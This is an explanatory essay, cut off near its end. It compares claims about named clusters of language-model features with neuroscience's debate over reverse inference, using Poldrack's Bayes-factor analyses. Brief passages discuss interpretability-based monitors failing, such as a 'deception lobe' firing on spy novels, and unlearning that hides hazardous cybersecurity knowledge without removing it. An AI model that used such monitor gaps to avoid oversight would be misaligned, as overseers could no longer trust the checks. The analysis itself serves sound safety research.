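# Reverse inference and parcellation in assigning functions to clusters of language-model features

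## What is claimed when a group of features is called a "math lobe"?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It computes many intermediate numbers to make each prediction, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers do. One common method breaks them down into components called features, each of which is active on some texts and inactive on most. Researchers have grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts, and *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls such groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain. One of the lobes it describes was active mainly on mathematics and computer code.

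Neuroscientists have argued over both steps for two decades. They call dividing a brain into regions parcellation, and inferring a mental process from activity in a region reverse inference. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see similar bottlenecks in the study of models. They argue that although tools reveal more and more of a model's internals, inferring a mechanism from them needs its own logic.

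### How text becomes internal activity

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so the vector at any layer is the original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The model uses the final total to compute a probability for each possible next token.

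Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute a single number. Neurons were the obvious place to look for meaning, but for some years interpreting them seemed nearly hopeless. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous example of a polysemantic neuron, one in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activity and letting the directions overlap slightly. If so, each neuron contributes to many directions, and the direction is the unit to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

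The case against using neurons as units of analysis weakened considerably in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned features that had replaced them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model on every pass, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further and argues that the field misread the original evidence. The named lobes, however, consist of learned features, so judging them has to start with how those features are learned.

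### Sparse autoencoders and features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Its encoder turns an activity vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each feature. Its decoder tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number in z. Training rewards a rebuilt vector close to the original, and it also rewards keeping activity in z low, so that most of the numbers are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a large body of text:

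L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Here ĥ is the rebuilt vector, the first term is the squared error, and the second adds up the feature activations. The constant λ sets how heavily those activations are penalized, so raising it leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Designers usually fix the length of each feature's direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the numbers in z and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making z any sparser. The full set of features from one trained SAE is its dictionary. The formula doesn't measure what the features mean or how the model later uses h.

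In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, so the features failed to capture up to 35% of it.

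One feature in the largest dictionary is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other monuments. It is also active on descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Templeton and colleagues wanted a label like this to meet two conditions. The concept should be reliably present when the feature is active, and changing the feature should change the model's behaviour to match. To test the second, they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Barez and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a feature. But nobody checks the second condition for each of the millions of features in a dictionary, so it is safer to use "feature"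 more loosely, to mean a direction that an SAE has found, which is active on some inputs and often has a readable theme.

The two conditions call for different experiments. For example, another feature from the same work is active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but inactive on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents errors in code, but added that these observations showed only that it responds to bugs, not that it affects the model. They then tested for an effect by changing the feature's activation. When they held it high on correct code, the model produced an invented error message. When they held it strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the fault.

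Grouping single features into lobes takes two more steps. The first is to score how much each pair of features co-activates, that is, how much more often than chance both are active in the same token, passage or document. The choice of unit matters because two features that never share a token may share nearly every document. The second is to cluster the features by these scores, which divides the dictionary into groups whose members co-activate more with one another than with other features. Each group is called a lobe, and the name alone implies nothing about what the group does.

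Experimenters can test this by ablation or steering, changing some activity while the model is running and comparing the output with the normal output. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activity to zero, to its average over many texts, or to the value it takes on a different input. Setting a whole group to zero can put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, which is one reason to prefer the other two methods. Steering amplifies activity or adds it where there was none, as in the bridge experiment.

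### Five claims about one cluster

An imaginary cluster, M, contains 500 of the 20,000 features in a dictionary. An algorithm grouped them because they tend to be active in the same documents. Someone looks through the documents, sees algebra and calculus, and labels the group a "math lobe". A person who uses that label could be claiming at least five different things.

The weakest claim is that **M is active on mathematical text**. For example, 60 of its features might be active on a typical page of an algebra textbook and 4 on a page of a novel. This is a correlation between the group's activity and a kind of text, and if that is all anyone means by M's function, "function" means only what M's activity correlates with. Li and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense, for features that tend to be active together within a document. Digits, equals signs and stiff textbook prose also correlate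 with mathematics, and M could be responding to any of them.

A second possibility is that **M carries information about mathematics**. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from M's activity alone. Suppose a probe predicts with 95% accuracy whether the answer to a problem is odd or even. This shows more than that M is active during mathematics, because a cluster could respond identically to every equation and carry only the information that an equation is present. But it is still a correlation, between the pattern of activity in M and the content of the problem. A probe can recover information that the model's later layers never use. Barez and colleagues do not count probing as mechanistic evidence unless it is paired with an intervention.

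To show that **the model uses the information**, an experimenter has to change M and see how the answer changes. For example, an experimenter can run the model on 7 + 5 and, partway through, replace M's activity with its activity on 7 + 6. If the answer changes from 12 to 13, something later in the model depends on the information in M. Here "function" means causal contribution to the answer. A drop in accuracy would be weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage make a model worse at sums. A shift to 13 ties the effect to the specific information that was swapped in.

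Effects of this kind can be hard to predict from activity alone. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the name John in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

Another claim is that **removing M harms mathematics and little else**. Suppose that ablating M cuts accuracy from 90% to 40% on arithmetic but only from 80% to 79% on translation, and that ablating a matched control, 500 other features from the same layer with similar levels of activity, leaves arithmetic at 88%. "Function" again means causal contribution, but the contribution must now be selective. Selectivity in M's effects can differ from selectivity in M's activity, and the swap from 12 to 13 doesn't predict it either.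 If the model uses M equally for sums, dates, prices and page numbers, removing M does broad damage. If a second route through the model can perform the same computation, removing M does hardly any damage. Barez and colleagues warn that a computation researchers have identified may be only one of several that jointly produce a behaviour.

Most people will take "math lobe" to mean that **M performs an operation**, either the mathematics as a whole or some part of it that one can name. For example, M might take two numbers that earlier layers have written into the residual stream and write their sum for later layers to use. "Function" here means a role in a mechanism, as in "the function of a carburettor is to mix air and fuel". M could do well on all the other tests without performing the addition itself. It could be passing the digits to an adder elsewhere in the model, in which case removing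 M would still wreck arithmetic and spare translation. To support the claim that M adds, an experimenter has to specify M's inputs and outputs, predict its output for untested pairs of numbers, and check the predictions, including on sums that appear outside mathematical text.

Templeton and colleagues came close to this with a single feature. It is active on the name of a program function when that function adds and inactive when it multiplies, and it distinguishes the two even when one function merely calls another. When the researchers held the feature at five times its highest normal value on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3. The feature evidently affects which operation the model carries out. This result does not show whether the feature does any of the adding, because a feature that only selected addition would have the same effect.

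### Subject matter and operation

What a text is about can differ from what a model computes while processing it. A biography of a mathematician is about mathematics, but predicting its next word may take no mathematics. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer a question about the calendar. To find which month comes six months after August, the model adds six to August's number, eight, and converts the result, 14, into February. The features that compute the sum repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition, rather than the period of 12 that the model's circular representation of the months might suggest. The model reuses the same mechanism across tasks.

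Because documents have subjects, co-activation within documents is almost bound to measure subject matter. Clustering by co-activation could therefore group the features that perform addition with the documents where they are most often active, and that group might not look mathematical. M could then fit the label "math" based on when its features are active, yet leave out features that do much of the model's arithmetic.

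### What a monitor or an editor needs

How much of this matters depends on how the label will be used. For sorting documents by topic, it is enough that M is active on mathematical text. A monitor, a program that tracks a cluster and raises an alarm, often also needs the cluster to be active whenever the model does the thing in question, even on texts about something else. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure than whether the concept is present when a feature is active, partly because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. They also cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of features for deception, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. If a "deception lobe" were active on spy novels, its activity would be poor evidence that the model was lying.

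Some monitoring only requires knowing a text's subject matter. In the companion piece *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and by what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is encouraging for labels that stand for a kind of text, but it doesn't show how well a label would track an operation the model performs.

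Editing depends on the causal claims. Anyone who deletes a cluster to remove an ability assumes that the deletion will harm that ability and little else, and that the ability will not survive by another route. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Ablating M might likewise reduce the model's score on written sums to chance but leave it able to add six months to August.

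## How were the math and dialogue lobes found?

The lobes come from a small open model and a publicly available SAE. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, a 2024 preprint published in *Entropy* in March 2025, Li and colleagues looked for structure among SAE features at three scales. They searched for parallelograms, such as the one that man, woman, king and queen are supposed to form, at the smallest scale and measured the shape of the whole cloud of features at the largest. They found the lobes at the middle scale.

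### From text to counts

The model was Gemma-2-2b, a 26-layer model from Google with about 2.6 billion parameters. It is a base model, trained to continue text but without the further training that produces a chatbot. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for this model and its larger relatives. Li and colleagues mainly used one with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12, about halfway through the model.

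Lieberum and colleagues trained this SAE on 4 billion tokens. They used a variant of the standard method that penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations, and that learns a threshold for each feature below which its activity is set to zero. On average, 41 features are active on a token. That number depends partly on which SAE is used, because they released several for each layer, some sparser than others.

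The text came from *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), a public collection drawn from 22 sources, including computer code, court opinions, chat logs and medical papers. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 of its documents through the model. They took at most one stretch of 1,024 tokens from each document and cut it into blocks of 256 tokens, which gives at most 200,000 blocks. The sample therefore includes only a small part of each long document, such as less than a tenth of an arXiv paper of average length.

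For each block, Li and colleagues recorded which features had an activation above 1 on at least one token. Two features counted as co-occurring if both were recorded for the same block, even if one was active on the third token and the other on the 250th. They chose such a long window to find features that are active in the same document, not just on the same token.

### The phi coefficient

Raw counts of shared blocks would be misleading, because a feature that is active almost everywhere shares many blocks with every other feature. The counts must be converted into an affinity score that accounts for how common each feature is. Li and colleagues tried five such scores and got their main results with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables.

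Suppose that, out of 1,000 blocks, one feature is active in 100, another is active in 80, and both are active in 60. The counts are:

| | Second feature active | Second feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature active | a = 60 | b = 40 | 100 |
| First feature inactive | c = 20 | d = 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The formula multiplies the two kinds of agreement, subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement, and scales the result by the totals:

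φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here phi is (60 × 880 − 40 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920), or 52,000 / 81,388, about 0.64. If the features were unrelated, they would share about 8 blocks by chance (a tenth of 80), and phi would be 0. A score of 1 means the features are always active in the same blocks, and a negative score means they share fewer blocks than expected by chance.

The other four scores use the same counts but treat chance differently. The table below compares the pair above with two unrelated pairs, each of which shares exactly as many blocks as chance predicts. The features in the first unrelated pair are active in 100 and 80 blocks, and those in the second are active in 900 each.

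| Score | Calculation | Related pair | Unrelated, rare | Unrelated, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | formula above | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard | blocks with both ÷ blocks with either | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Dice | twice the blocks with both ÷ sum of the two features' totals | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Overlap | blocks with both ÷ total for the rarer feature | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Simple matching | blocks with both or neither ÷ all blocks | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

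Only phi gives both unrelated pairs a score of zero. The Jaccard, Dice and overlap scores are higher for two common but unrelated features than for the related pair. Simple matching gives high scores to almost any two rare features, since most blocks contain neither. Li and colleagues preferred phi for a different reason, which was that its lobes best matched the directions of the features.

### Spectral clustering

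With 16,000 features there are more than 130 million pairs to score. Spectral clustering uses these scores to sort the features into groups. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes the items as points in a network, with each pair joined by a link weighted by their similarity. The method then searches for a way to divide the network so that links between groups are weak and links within each group are strong.

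Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the method gives each feature a number and looks for numbers that make the following sum small, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between features i and j:

Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

A strong link between two features with very different numbers adds a lot to the sum, so strongly linked features end up with similar numbers. In an example with four features, for equals signs, Greek letters, greetings and usernames, the first two have a link of 0.6, the last two also have a link of 0.6, and every other link is 0.05. Giving the mathematical pair the number 1 and the chat pair −1 makes the sum 0.8. Pairing equals signs with greetings and Greek letters with usernames instead would make it 5.2. Giving all four features the same number would make the sum zero but separate nothing, so the method looks for the next-best solution.

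In practice the best numbers come from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights. For k groups, the algorithm computes k eigenvectors, which give each feature k coordinates. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then finds k centres among the resulting points and assigns each feature to the nearest centre. Li and colleagues used a standard implementation, scikit-learn's *SpectralClustering*, which adjusts the calculation for how strongly each feature is linked to all the others. K-means can give different answers from different starting points, so by default the software tries ten and keeps the best result.

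Phi can be negative, and Li and colleagues' description of their method does not mention what they did about negative scores. Von Luxburg assumes that similarities are never negative, and scikit-learn's documentation warns users to supply only non-negative scores and says that the algorithm does not check. For rare features the negative scores are small (the pair in the example would score only about −0.10 if the two features never shared a block), but there could be many millions of such pairs.

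The user also has to choose how many groups the algorithm makes. Li and colleagues show the results for two and three, but the software would also have returned ten if they had chosen that number. Whatever the number, the algorithm puts every feature into exactly one group, even if the feature fits several about equally well.

### How the lobes got their names

At this point the lobes were only numbered lists of features. To find out what each one specialised in, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents from the Pile through the model, again divided into blocks of 256 tokens. For each block, they calculated the proportion of each lobe's features that was active and recorded which lobe had the highest proportion. They then counted how often each lobe ranked highest for each type of document.

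Using proportions stops a large lobe from winning just because it is large. If 400 of one lobe's 8,000 features are active in a block and 240 of another's 4,000 are, the second lobe wins by 6% to 5%. But counting wins ignores the margin. If the second lobe won every block of computer code by 6% to 5%, the chart would show it winning 100% of code, even though both lobes were active throughout and the first had more active features. The labels therefore show which lobe was most active relative to its size on a type of text, but give little information about how selective its activity was.

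When the researchers divided the features into two lobes, the lobes were roughly equal in size. One was more active mostly on code and mathematics, and the other on English prose. Dividing the features into three lobes mainly split the English lobe into a part that was more active on short text and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and a part that was more active on scientific papers. The short text and dialogue part is the "dialogue lobe". The code and mathematics lobe is the "math lobe", although neither division separated mathematics from programming.

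Li and colleagues compared the results of all five affinity scores on two-dimensional maps of the features, and report that each score produced a code-and-math lobe. They do not make the same claim for the dialogue lobe. The agreement among scores is good evidence that the code-and-math lobe does not depend on quirks of phi, but it is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because all five scores use the same counts from the same documents.

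The "document types" are the sources that make up the Pile. Some have a clear subject. DeepMind Mathematics, for example, consists of problems in areas such as algebra, calculus and probability. Others are much more mixed, such as Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that Gao and colleagues describe as covering everything from programming to gardening to Buddhism. A mathematics paper on arXiv could reasonably be classed as either mathematics or scientific writing.

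The dialogue label is harder to interpret than the math label. The Pile's chat logs come from help channels for the Ubuntu operating system, and its parliamentary proceedings come from the European Parliament, in 21 languages. Both contain people addressing one another, which fits the label. But a group of features could also win on the parliamentary text because much of it is not in English, or because it has many names and formal greetings. Counting wins by source cannot separate these explanations, but comparing dialogue with narrative prose on the same topic and in the same language would help.

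### Do the lobes match the directions of the features?

The clustering used only the counts of shared blocks. Each feature also has a direction, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether features in the same lobe point in similar directions. The answer was not obvious. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post they cite, points out that in an explanation based on superposition alone, the exact placement of the directions doesn't matter as long as they are nearly at right angles.

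In the simplest evidence, which doesn't involve lobes, Li and colleagues found that features and their nearest neighbours in direction had higher phi coefficients than randomly chosen pairs. The effect was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

To test the lobes themselves, the researchers first clustered the features a second time, using the similarity of their directions instead of their co-activation. They then compared the two sets of groups with a score called adjusted mutual information. Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing a feature's group in one clustering tells you about its group in the other. Some of it arises by chance, so the adjusted score subtracts the amount expected from random groupings, E(MI), and rescales the rest. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *adjusted_mutual_info_score*, the formula is:

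AMI = [MI − E(MI)] / [average entropy of the two clusterings − E(MI)]

Entropy here measures how uncertain a feature's group is before you know anything else about the feature. The score is 1 when the two clusterings are identical, whatever the groups are called, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the direction-based groups and recalculated the score to see how large it could be by chance. The real score was 954 standard deviations away from what shuffling produced.

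In their other test, they predicted each feature's lobe from its direction. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 80% of the features and tested it on the other 20%. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each lobe, so that always guessing the largest lobe would not score well. For comparison, they replaced the features' directions with random ones and trained new classifiers. The result with the real directions was 74 standard deviations better.

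These numbers leave no real doubt that the lobes and the directions are related, although beating random labels and random directions is a fairly easy test. But they don't show how closely the two match, because with thousands of features, shuffled scores vary so little that even a modest match can be hundreds of standard deviations from chance. Suppose two methods each divide 16,000 features into equal halves and agree on 64% of the features, where chance would give 50%. The adjusted mutual information would be only about 0.06, yet by a standard approximation it would be roughly 900 standard deviations from the shuffled average. The lobes and the directions could therefore disagree on many features even with a figure of 954.

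### Evidence without intervention

Li and colleagues did not ablate or steer any of the lobes. They measured only activity on ordinary text and the directions of features in a trained SAE. Of the five claims about the imaginary cluster M, their evidence supports the first, that the cluster is active on a certain kind of text. The match between the groups and feature directions is evidence that M lacked, and it shows that the groups are not just a product of how the researchers counted shared blocks. But it is a fact about how features are arranged, and it doesn't show what the model would lose without them.

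It is also unclear why the arrangement exists. In the journal version, Li and colleagues write that they "have not explained *why* this structure forms" and call for work on its origin. It may come from the text. Apollo Research's post describes an imaginary space in which every sentence on the internet is a point and sentences with similar meanings are close together. The points would form clusters because many sentences resemble one another, but the clusters would be a property of the world and of the dataset, and not necessarily the parts from which the space is built. On this view, code and mathematics might form a lobe simply because they look alike and differ from ordinary prose.

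The same post argues that the placement of features is probably very important for the model's computation. Its main example is an earlier finding that the days of the week lie in order on a circle. If order is preserved, something more than general similarity must be shaping the feature directions. Co-activation counts cannot show whether anything like this is true of the lobes.

Li and colleagues describe their "atom", "brain" and "galaxy" scales as "playful analogies" that "are not meant to be precise". Even so, in their abstract they liken the code-and-math lobe to the functional lobes seen in fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They chose the word "lobe" because neurons with similar functions often sit near one another in the brain. The features have no such physical location. All 16,000 describe the same vector at the same layer, and two features are "close"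 only in that their directions are similar.

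## What did neuroscience learn about inferring a process from activity?

The code-and-math lobe was named for the kinds of text on which it was most active. Researchers have named many brain regions in a similar way. Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012) gives the example of a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere. It was more active when people looked at words than when they looked at checkerboards, so the experimenters assigned it the function of recognizing the visual form of words. This is forward inference, reasoning from a known task to the activity it produces. If the patch was then active during a new task, other researchers could conclude that the task involved recognizing words. Inferring a process from activity in this way is called reverse inference.

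### An invalid argument that can still be useful

Reverse inference became controversial after Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of it in the discussion sections of fMRI papers, his own included. The argument usually runs like this:

1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In earlier studies, area Z was active when process X was thought to be under way.
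3. Therefore, process X was under way during task A.

In one of Poldrack's examples, people playing an economic game could punish players who had cheated them. The dorsal striatum, an area deep in the brain, was active when they did so, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another example, the striatum of rats was more active while they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

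The argument is deductively invalid because it affirms the consequent. It has the same form as "if it has rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; therefore it has rained", which fails because a sprinkler could have wet the grass. The argument would be valid if area Z were active only when X was under way, but the second premise doesn't establish that.

Much good scientific reasoning is invalid in this sense, and Poldrack did not want to ban reverse inference. In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani separate two uses of it that the debate had not distinguished. The weak use suggests a hypothesis worth testing, and the strong use offers a reason to accept one. Activity in the striatum is a good reason to test whether people enjoy punishing cheats, but whether it is also a reason to believe that they do depends on the relevant probabilities.

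### The Bayesian version

Bayes' rule gives the probability that process X is under way, given that area Z is active:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability of X before anyone looks at the brain, and P(X | Z) is the posterior. The contribution of the brain activity is easier to see if the rule uses odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p):

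posterior odds = prior odds × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The ratio on the right is the Bayes factor. If the area is as likely to be active without the process as with it, the Bayes factor is 1 and the activity is no evidence either way. Forward inference alone isn't enough to calculate the Bayes factor, because it gives P(Z | X) but not P(Z | not X), which depends on everything else that activates the area.

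Poldrack tried this on Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons with reported activity inside a cube 20 mm wide centred on a point in the region.

| | Language | Not language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 | 365 |
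| Not active | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

The region was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5%). The ratio of these two rates, the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. Poldrack cites a convention that treats a factor of 1 to 3 as weak evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong. Activity in the region was therefore only weak evidence of language processing, even though this is one of the best-known pairings of a brain region with a mental function.

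With a prior of 50%, a factor of 2.3 gives a posterior of 69%. But language accounted for only 27% of the comparisons in the database. Of the 365 comparisons with activity in the region, 166 (45%) involved language, so always guessing "language" from the activity would have been wrong more often than right.

The result is low because the region's activity is not very selective for language. If the region had been active in the same 19.1% of language comparisons but in only 1% of the others, the Bayes factor would have been about 19, and a prior of 50% would have become 95%.

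The size of the region also matters. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four sizes around the same point. The table gives his Bayes factors and the posteriors they produce from three priors.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 21% | 71% | 96% |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 16% | 63% | 94% |

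Smaller cubes were more selective, presumably because a large cube includes neighbouring tissue that does other things. Broca's area, as anatomists often draw it, has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, which puts it towards the bottom of the table. The figure for the smallest cube is probably the least certain, because that cube has 1/125 of the volume of the 20 mm cube and far fewer reported activations are likely to fall inside it.

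The prior matters more than the size of the cube, and it is often low in practice. Researchers tend to use reverse inference when they did not set out to manipulate the process, for instance to explain unexpected activity. Getting from a prior of 10% to a posterior of 95% would take a Bayes factor of 171. Poldrack suggests raising the prior instead, by choosing a task that is likely to involve the process or by finding other evidence for it. He cites a study of moral dilemmas in which the researchers took brain activity as a sign of emotion. People in the study also took longer to approve of pushing someone off a bridge to save several others than to disapprove, which suggested that they had to overcome an emotional response to approve.

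### The iPhone column

In October 2011 *The New York Times* published an opinion piece by Martin Lindstrom, a branding consultant, titled "You Love Your iPhone. Literally." To find out whether iPhones were addictive, Lindstrom had scanned the brains of eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 while exposing them to the sound and sight of a ringing, vibrating iPhone. He reported a "flurry of activation" in the insular cortex, a fold of tissue deep in each side of the brain, which he linked to feelings of love and compassion. He concluded that his subjects loved their phones rather than being addicted to them.

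Poldrack replied in a letter signed by 44 other neuroscientists, which he reproduces in the slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. They objected that the insular cortex is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making its activity is linked to negative emotions more often than positive ones.

The figure of one third limits what Lindstrom could have learned. Even if love always activated the insular cortex, Bayes' rule would give a posterior of P(love) divided by one third, or three times the prior. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that people love their phones could raise that to 15% at most.

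The same newspaper had already published a different interpretation of insula activity. A 2007 opinion piece about an imaging study of voters described it as a sign of disgust at the presidential candidate John Edwards.

### Attempts to rescue the inference

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2014 that critics of reverse inference had used the wrong test. Poldrack's Bayes factor compares one process with everything else the brain might be doing, but researchers often want to compare two particular hypotheses, such as whether people make a moral judgement by emotion or by deliberate reasoning. The relevant ratio is then P(Z | emotion) / P(Z | reasoning). Suppose a region is active in 40% of tasks that involve emotion, 10% of tasks that involve reasoning and 40% of all others. Activity there is almost useless as a sign of emotion in general, but it favours emotion over reasoning by four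 to one.

This is an improvement when the two hypotheses cover the plausible options, but otherwise the comparison can favour a process that isn't happening. If people made the judgement by recalling a rule, and recalling rules also activated the region, the ratio would still be four to one in favour of emotion. Calzavarini and Cevolani discuss this as a general weakness of inference to the best explanation, which can only choose among explanations someone has thought of, all of which may be bad.

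Another defence is to hold the task fixed. A region that responds to dozens of things across psychology may respond to only one of them during reading. *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (Hutzler, 2014) proposed estimating the probabilities from earlier studies of the same task. Klein shows that with enough care the inference even becomes deductively valid. If the region's function in reading is to recognize words, and it is active in this experiment, which involves reading, then it is recognizing words.

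Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis but thought it supported his own point. Researchers rarely have data from very similar tasks when they draw a reverse inference, and they almost always use it where they don't know what to expect. Klein adds that researchers can disagree about which tasks count as the same. For example, Kanwisher and colleagues found a patch of cortex that was more active when people looked at faces than at houses, and took this as support for a module specialized for faces. Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison but regarded recognizing faces and houses as two versions of one process, so they interpreted the difference as a fact about how that process works. The data could not be used to choose between these interpretations, because each depended on a different assumption about the tasks.

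The most ambitious response was decoding, in which researchers train a classifier on patterns of activity across the brain, instead of relying on single regions, and test whether it can tell what new people are doing. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) describes a classifier that identified, with more than 80% accuracy, which of eight tasks a person was performing, after training only on other people's brain activity. Another chose correctly among 26 options more than half the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. When it made mistakes, it often confused similar tasks from different studies, which suggests that it was detecting something about the mental processes and not just the details of each experiment.

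These results show that brain activity can be used to predict what someone is doing. But a classifier can only choose from a list of possible answers, and Poldrack and Yarkoni warn that accuracy is often high because the list is short. According to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017), researchers usually sacrifice generality for such accuracy, tying the classifier to one context with little evidence that it would work at new sites or with new experimental designs.

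Even a classifier that worked everywhere would not show that the activity it decodes is the process itself. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. In predictive reverse inference, brain activity only has to be a reliable sign of a process, as a fever is a sign of infection. In functional reverse inference, the activity is supposed to be the process at work. Decoding supports the first kind of claim, and Weiskopf argues that researchers often present it as if it supported the second. He cites a study that decoded reinforcement, the processing of wins and losses, from 30% of all voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain image), spread over virtually every major division of the brain. This information evidently reaches most of the brain, but it would be odd to say that most of the brain has the function of processing it.

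Weiskopf also objects to inferring functions from a classifier's weights, the numbers that determine how much each voxel counts. Changing a classifier's settings can make it more accurate but its weights less stable and harder to interpret biologically. Training doesn't distinguish causes from effects, so a classifier can use activity that follows from a process as readily as activity that produces it.

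Researchers can also learn from imaging without naming a region's function. *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) uses "forward inference" in a narrower sense, for choosing between two theories that disagree about whether two conditions involve different processes. In one theory of memory, clearly remembering a word and merely knowing that it is familiar differ only in the strength of a single memory signal. In another, they draw on two kinds of memory. Henson and colleagues found one region that was more active for remembering and a second that was more active for knowing, and both were more active for either than for new words. A single signal that varied only in strength should not produce that pattern, whatever the regions do. The argument assumes that a process uses the same regions in every condition of an experiment.

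Henson's follow-up shows how much such a conclusion depends on the theories being compared. The region's greater activity for knowing might have reflected the effort of checking an uncertain memory. So he and his colleagues asked people how confident they were, and found that the region was most active for low-confidence answers, whether people judged the word old or new. That result fitted a single memory signal plus a checking process, which neither original theory had included.

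### Is the anterior cingulate selective for pain?

Poldrack's calculation for Broca's area used a few thousand comparisons that people had labelled by hand. Neurosynth, which Tal Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011, automated the work. It extracts words and the coordinates of reported activity from published papers, then calculates how strongly each word is associated with activity at each point in the brain. By June 2015 it covered 10,903 studies, and two researchers used it to try to settle a long argument about one region.

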